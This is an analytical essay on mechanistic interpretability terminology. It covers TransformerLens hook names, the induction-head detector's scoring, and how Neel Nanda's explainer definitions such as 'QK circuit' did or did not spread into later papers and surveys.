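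The renaming has already produced one mistake in the documentation. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `attn.hook_out` as the new name for both the attention output and `resid_mid`. But `resid_mid` is the attention output plus `resid_pre`, so one name can't refer to both. The code in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.block module* instead takes `resid_mid` from the input to the second LayerNorm, which is the right place in GPT-2. Someone who followed the list to get `resid_mid` would get only the attention output, and no error would appear because the array would have the expected shape.

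A name can also refer to the same place in a model while the values there differ between versions of a library. Older versions of TransformerLens adjusted a model's weights by default when loading it, partly so that each layer's contribution to the residual stream had a mean of zero. The library now leaves the weights unchanged unless the user turns on a compatibility mode. The older processing would have turned a stream vector of (1, 1, 7, 7) into (−3, −3, 3, 3). The predictions stay the same because LayerNorm subtracts the mean anyway, but the vector's length falls from 10 to 6. Two people who measure the size of GPT-2's residual stream could therefore use the same name and report different results.

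The old and new hook names return different arrays for at least one architecture, AltUp (short for "alternating updates"), which keeps several residual vectors at each position. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.altup_block module*, the new name, `hook_in`, returns the whole stack, while the old name, `hook_resid_pre`, returns only the active vector. The old name therefore still refers to a single stream, even though the model has several.

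Removing the old names would affect other software and teaching material. An example in Smithery's *transformer lens interpretability*, a guide for AI agents, uses the name `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` to load a sparse autoencoder from the library SAELens. The tutorial *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* also directs learners to the old name.

### "Feature" and "latent"

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) returns one number for each of its learned units. Some people call these units "features" and others call them "latents", and the choice matters. The *Glossary* of an online book on mechanistic interpretability first defines a feature as "a property of the input that a network represents internally", then describes features as directions. It defines "dead features" as "SAE latent dimensions that never activate".

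A dead unit outputs zero on every input, so it does not correspond to any property the network has been shown to represent. Under the glossary's first definition, a "dead feature" therefore need not be a feature. The term "dead latent" would avoid this contradiction and let researchers use evidence to determine whether a latent corresponds to a feature.

Even this glossary uses both "feature" and "latent". It describes Neuronpedia, a website for examining what such units respond to, as a platform for "SAE features", but it uses "latent" to explain what a dead feature is.

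The meaning of "circuit" has also changed with these tools. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) present *circuit-tracer*, a library that identifies the features responsible for a given output and joins them into a directed graph, which they call a circuit. Nanda used the word for a subset of the model's weights and non-linearities that computes some features from others. The graph for one output may show only part of what those weights can do, so two prompts can produce different "circuits" from the same mechanism.

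### What the head detector measures

TransformerLens has a function, `detect_head`, that scores every head in a model as a possible "induction_head". The code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py* (2026) works as follows:

1. It runs the model on text that the user chooses and saves each head's attention pattern.
2. It builds a grid of zeros and ones, with a one wherever a head would attend to the token just after an earlier copy of the current token.
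3. It adds up the head's attention at the ones and divides by all the attention the head paid.

The function never reads `v`, `z` or `result`, so it can't detect whether the head copies the tokens it attends to. Someone who relies on it will call any head an induction head if it puts a large share of its attention on the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token. An anti-induction head, which attends to the right token but makes the model less likely to predict it, can get an equally high score. The code comments link to Nanda's entry on induction heads, which gives a stricter definition because it also requires the head to predict the token.

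The score also differs from the prefix matching score of Olsson and colleagues. In the earlier example, "lamp seven of green lamp seven of", a head gave weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 to the right tokens, for a prefix matching score of 0.8. With the extra token at the start, the text has eight positions, and the weights at each position add up to one. The detector's default score is

(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 8 = 0.30

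Even a perfect induction head could score only 3/8, or 0.375, because the first five positions have no earlier copy to match. Its score would be lower still on a text with fewer repeats. Users can tell the function to ignore attention to the starting token, or choose a second measure based on the differences between the expected and actual patterns. If our head puts all its remaining attention on the starting token, the four combinations are:

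| Measure | Starting token counted | Starting token ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attention (default) | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| One minus the average difference per position | 0.225 | 0.925 |

All four describe the same head on the same text, so a reader can't use a threshold from a paper without also knowing the measure, the text and the settings. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.head_detector module* recommends the default measure for quick exploration and the second for precise work, but both use only attention.

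The April 2026 code also appears to contain an oversight. If a user asks for a named type of head and supplies a list of texts, the function calls itself on each text without passing on the chosen settings. A request to ignore the starting token then has no effect, and the user gets no warning. The project's automated tests run 96% of the statements in this file, including these lines, but a test can run a line without checking that it does what the user asked.

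Like TransformerLens, mlxterp uses attention patterns to identify heads. The functions in its *Attention Visualization Guide* label them as "induction" or "previous token".

### How courses introduce the term

*Induction* (Demidov and Goswami, 2024), a course page from Northeastern University, first defines an induction head by two conditions, prefix matching and copying. Later, while explaining a graph in which prefix matching scores rise during training, it calls the induction head a "prefix matching attention head", which drops the copying condition. This is marked as an assumption. The shorter definition is fine for that graph, but a student who used it to choose heads for an ablation could include some that suppress the token they attend to.

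Another mistake on the page is more likely to confuse a beginner. In Demidov and Goswami's example, "cat sat" appears and "cat" later comes up again. They write that the previous-token head recalls that "sat" followed "cat", but it is the induction head that finds "sat". The previous-token head only recorded, at the position of "sat", that the token before it was "cat".

The page also starts with the few-shot sense of in-context learning, then measures it by the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. Demidov notices the problem and objects that this score gives little information about performance on concrete tasks.

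ARENA, a training programme for people who want to work on AI safety, teaches induction heads through coding exercises. An independent companion to the exercises, *ARENA week 4 • Intro to Mech Interp*, begins with the two-head mechanism and ranks the evidence for it. Attention patterns provide "clues", attribution shows how much a component contributed to an answer, and the weights show the mechanism itself. By that standard, the TransformerLens detector supplies only the evidence from attention patterns.

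The companion's order suits a course because students learn what they are looking for before they measure it. The companion's standard would be hard to meet in a large model, whereas a detector lets a researcher narrow hundreds of heads to a few, and anyone with the same model, text and settings can check the result. *Some common confusion about induction heads* similarly treats the scores as useful signals that leave a lot unknown about each head.

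Checking the missing condition would take little extra code. A researcher could take a head's `result` at the second "lamp", multiply it by W_U, and compare the entry for "seven" with the average entry. A value well above average would suggest that the head copies the token, and a value well below average would suggest that the head suppresses it. This check ignores the final LayerNorm and any effect that passes through later layers, but it would distinguish an induction head from an anti-induction head. If the library's developers kept the test as it is, "induction attention" would be a more accurate name for it.

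## How did the informal definitions reach papers and surveys?

A researcher who wrote about "QK circuits" in 2024 could have learned the term from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, where it first appeared, or from the explainer or a wiki. They could also have met it in a course or in code, since TransformerLens calls one particular matrix `QK`. These routes overlap, because Nanda wrote both the explainer and the original TransformerLens library, and people who teach courses may have read either.

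### Why shared wording proves little

Nanda co-wrote the 2021 paper and the 2022 paper on induction heads, so a definition that matches the explainer will often match a paper too. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for the podcast AXRP (2023), said that Nanda had worked with Chris Olah on transformer circuits at Anthropic and was now producing resources to help build the field. Anyone who picked up Nanda's phrasing that year could have got it from the papers, the explainer or an interview like this one.

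The problem also arises with papers that Nanda did not write. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which reposts research Anthropic published in 2024, describes superposition as a layer of dimension n representing "many more than n features". This is close to Nanda's wording, "more than n features in an n dimensional activation space". But its authors did not need a glossary, because they could draw on *Toy Models of Superposition*, an earlier Anthropic paper that they cite.

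The explainer's purpose also makes its influence hard to detect. The first use Nanda intended was looking up terms while reading papers, and someone who does that will probably cite the paper, not the explainer. The explainer might therefore appear in very few reference lists even if people use it as he intended. He also tells readers who can't find a term to google it or search Alignment Forum, which could lead them to the wiki tags.

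A better test is to follow details peculiar to one source. Scholars who compare manuscripts do something similar: if two copies share an odd mistake, one scribe probably copied the other, or both copied the same earlier text. Four details of the explainer are distinctive enough to try:

- the name "QK circuit" for the d_model-by-d_model matrix W_QK;
- the phrase "full QK circuit" for the vocabulary-sized matrix;
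- the coined term "bottleneck superposition";
- the claim that the ROME paper introduced activation patching.

### "QK circuit" for the smaller matrix

In their 2022 paper, Olsson and colleagues explain that they had coined "QK circuit" "to refer specifically to the entire transformation" from tokens to a head's attention pattern. Nanda was one of them, but in the explainer he used the term for W_QK, which leaves out the embeddings. Later authors who use it for W_QK therefore agree with the explainer rather than with the inventors' stated meaning.

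Searches of arXiv, a server where researchers post papers, turned up seven later papers that explain what they mean by the term. Six use the smaller meaning:

- *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), a survey by Javier Ferrando and colleagues, defines the QK circuit as W_Q W_K^T, a d-by-d matrix, where d is the width of the residual stream.
- *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Zhengfu He and colleagues, uses the name for a head's W_Q and W_K.
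- *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), by Xuyang Ge and colleagues, treats it as an operation that takes two residual stream vectors and returns a score.
- *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) also defines it as an operation on two vectors.
- *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) analyses it through W_Q W_K^T, applied to the residual stream at the head's own layer.
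- *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) studies it as the single matrix W_QK.

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) is the exception, since it keeps the embeddings and gives the matrix as W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_E. The seven papers are not a random sample, and they are not fully independent, because He, Ge and Xipeng Qiu worked on both the second and the third in the list.

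This may reflect the explainer's influence, but it could also have come from other sources. TransformerLens uses the smaller matrix too, and the 2021 paper's appendix lists W_QK with that size. Ferrando and colleagues credit their rearrangement of the attention formula to two 2021 sources, one by Elhage and colleagues and the other by a separate group led by Kobayashi. A reader could have started from either one without opening the explainer.

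Researchers also had a practical reason to prefer the smaller matrix. In 2021, tokens were the obvious things to compare, because a reader can recognise them. Sparse autoencoders later made it possible to describe a residual stream vector as a sum of features instead. Suppose position i contains feature a with strength 2 and feature b with strength 1, and position j contains feature c with strength 3. With vectors written as rows, the attention score is

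(2a + b) W_QK (3c)^T = 6 a W_QK c^T + 3 b W_QK c^T

He et al. and Ge et al. both expand attention scores into terms, each of which shows how much one pair of features contributes to the score. This expansion works in any layer.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits up the weights instead of the activations. It writes W_Q and W_K each as a sum of simple pieces, so W_QK becomes a sum over pairs of pieces, one from each matrix. This decomposition also needs a name for the matrix without the embeddings. The one paper in the sample that keeps the older meaning studies small attention-only models and gives its equations for a single layer, where a head reads the embeddings directly. The choice of meaning seems to match the kind of analysis at least as closely as it matches any glossary.

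Nanda's explainer misprints W_Q W_K^T as W_Q^T W_K, and the same misprint in a paper would be strong evidence that someone had used the explainer. Ferrando and colleagues, He and colleagues and *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* all use matrices of the shape Nanda gave, but with the correct product. This is only weak evidence that they didn't draw on the explainer, since anyone who checked the shapes would have corrected the misprint.

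### Two names that hardly spread

An arXiv search for "full QK circuit" returned ten excerpts, none of which contained the phrase. Ten excerpts are very few, and the search could not show whether the phrase is common in courses or notebooks. Still, *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* refers to the vocabulary-sized matrix that the phrase names, and calls it the "QK (Query-Key) circuit", without "full".

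"Bottleneck superposition" spread a little further. One search found it in a single paper, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, which Nanda co-authored and which was published five months after the explainer. The paper mentions the term only in brackets, as another name for "representational superposition". Its main terms are "representational" and "computational" superposition, and it treats "neuron superposition", which Nanda also coined, as an example of the computational kind.

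The distinction lasted better than the names for it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* groups the residual stream with queries, keys and values, as Nanda had, and attributes the extra interference among neurons to their non-linear functions. Shi and colleagues still made a similar distinction in 2026. Counting uses of the phrase "bottleneck superposition" would miss both examples. But *Toy Models of Superposition* had already studied both cases, so the distinction alone doesn't show that a later paper drew on the explainer.

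### The ROME claim and a pair of landmarks

The claim that ROME introduced activation patching is worded in many ways, so a phrase search would miss most repetitions of it. Surveys are a better place to look, because writing one requires deciding whom to credit.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) does not repeat the claim. In the survey, "activation patching" covers several methods, including ROME's causal tracing, the mediation analysis of Vig and colleagues and the interchange interventions of Geiger and colleagues. Readers who skim might still come away with Nanda's version, because the survey's table of methods lists the ROME paper and Redwood's study as key examples of activation patching but neither of the 2020 papers. Saphra and Wiegreffe's correction of Nanda at least shows that other researchers had noticed what he wrote.

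Bereska and Gavves illustrate the method with a clean input about the Colosseum in Rome and a corrupted input about the Eiffel Tower in Paris. Nanda's explainer uses the same two landmarks with the roles reversed. This match is more specific than any between the definitions, and it suggests that his teaching reached the survey. It doesn't show that the explainer was the source, since the survey also cites two later posts by Nanda on patching, *How to Think About Activation Patching* and one on attribution patching, a faster approximation. Famous landmarks in capital cities are also an easy example to think of independently.

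### What the surveys define, and whom they credit

Bereska and Gavves wrote that the most accessible introductions to the field were "scattered in a blog or list format". They cite seven examples, including three by Nanda, one of which is the explainer. Their bibliography lists the pages where each work is cited, and the only page listed for the explainer is page 2, where the quoted sentence appears. So they knew about the explainer but did not cite it for any definition.

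They had certainly read a good deal of Nanda's informal writing, since the bibliography lists 12 pieces that he wrote alone. They also say that they want to address the field's "research debt", just as Nanda did, but they cite Olah and Carter for the phrase. For most of the terms compared here, the 2024 surveys credit papers:

| Survey | Term | Definition, in brief | Work credited nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
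| Bereska and Gavves | Feature | A unit of representation that does not split into simpler independent factors | *Zoom In* |
| Bereska and Gavves | Superposition | More features than neurons, in overlapping combinations of neurons | *Toy Models of Superposition* |
| Rai and colleagues | Circuit | A subgraph responsible for a specific behaviour | *Zoom In* |
| Rai and colleagues | Residual stream | The sequence of a token's representations across layers | *A Mathematical Framework* |
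| Ferrando and colleagues | QK circuit | W_Q W_K^T | Kobayashi and colleagues; *A Mathematical Framework* |

Some of Nanda's more careful distinctions did not reach Bereska and Gavves's survey. They count neurons in their definition of superposition, whereas Nanda counted dimensions so that his definition would also cover the residual stream. He also avoided the word "polysemantic" for spaces with no privileged basis. Bereska and Gavves write in a figure caption that calling the axes of such a space "neurons" is meaningless, but then describe "polysemantic neurons" in such a space.

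Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) are more likely to have drawn on an informal definition. In *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, they define a feature as a human-interpretable property of the input that a model encodes in its activations. They credit *Zoom In* for their division of the field into features, circuits and universality, but that paper mostly defined a feature as something inside the network. Their definition is closer to Nanda's. It could also have come from a 2022 essay by Olah, since Bereska and Gavves cite that essay for a similar view of features as meaningful input patterns that a network encodes.

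The closest match in wording is between two descriptions of induction circuits. Nanda describes an induction circuit as two heads, a previous-token head and an induction head, that work together "to detect and continue repeated subsequences". Rai and colleagues name the same two heads and describe the circuit's task as "detecting and continuing repeated subsequences". They correctly credit the discovery to Elhage and colleagues, but their description resembles Nanda's. This is the best sign in any of the surveys that the explainer's language spread, though Nanda may well have used the phrase in his other teaching material, and Rai and colleagues could have picked it up there or from another paper.

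Rai and colleagues' general account of the field, however, uses the 2021 paper's wording. They compare it to a programmer reverse engineering "complicated binaries into human-readable source code", whereas Nanda made the same comparison with "a compiled program binary". The survey has phrases that match each source, so Rai and colleagues probably learned from more than one.

### Surveys that learn from surveys

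By 2025, an author could learn the vocabulary from a survey without reading the explainer or the original papers. *Unboxing the Black Box* cites Bereska and Gavves, Rai and colleagues, and the review by Sharkey and colleagues. It calls a feature the "fundamental unit of neural network representations". This resembles Nanda's claim about building blocks, but it is much closer to Bereska and Gavves, who define features as "the fundamental units of neural network representations". Their survey, which the paper cites, is therefore the more likely source.

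The hedging in *Zoom In* disappeared as the definition passed from a paper to a survey to another survey, although Bereska and Gavves still warned that the notion of a feature was "central yet elusive". Hedging can be lost in a similar way when someone reads only the top bullet of a glossary entry, but the explainer need not have played any part here.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al.) isn't much of a test of whether informal definitions shaped papers, because its nearly 30 authors include Nanda and Joseph Bloom, who edited LessWrong's description of sparse autoencoders. When the same people write papers, forum posts and wiki pages, the documents may agree even if none influenced another.

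Rai and colleagues also write that they take their definition of mechanistic interpretability from Saphra and Wiegreffe. It is the broad technical definition, which covers any work that describes a model's internals. Such clear evidence is rare, and here it identifies the source without any need to compare wording. None of the definitions that match the explainer comes with a similar acknowledgement.

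### Citation counts and anecdotes

A citation count would be a poor measure of the explainer's influence. The text is on Dynalist, on Nanda's own site and linked through an Alignment Forum post, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer*, so a count for one address could miss citations of the others. A count would also give Bereska and Gavves's mention of the explainer as a useful introduction the same weight as a citation for a definition, and it would miss readers who looked up a word there and then cited a paper.

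Few studies examine the field's terminology. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace how the meaning of "mechanistic" drifted between two research communities, but they cover only that word and do not show where researchers learned terms such as "QK circuit". A researcher could ask people which documents they learned from, or compare drafts and lecture notes from before and after December 2022. Without such work, most accounts of how people learned these terms are anecdotal.

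One example is Pratik Doshi's undated *Review: A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Doshi gives the QK circuit the dimensions (d_model, d_model), which is Nanda's usage, although the paper under review usually used the term for the larger matrix. The review's reference list has two items, "Neel's Walkthrough of the Paper" followed by the paper itself.

Doshi may have learned the term from Nanda, but the paper's appendix gives W_QK the same dimensions, and the walkthrough is a different resource from the explainer. The review illustrates how an informal source could change what a reader takes from a paper, though it can't show that this happened, even for Doshi.

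There is even less evidence that the wikis influenced the definitions in these papers and surveys, since nothing connects any of those definitions to a wiki tag.
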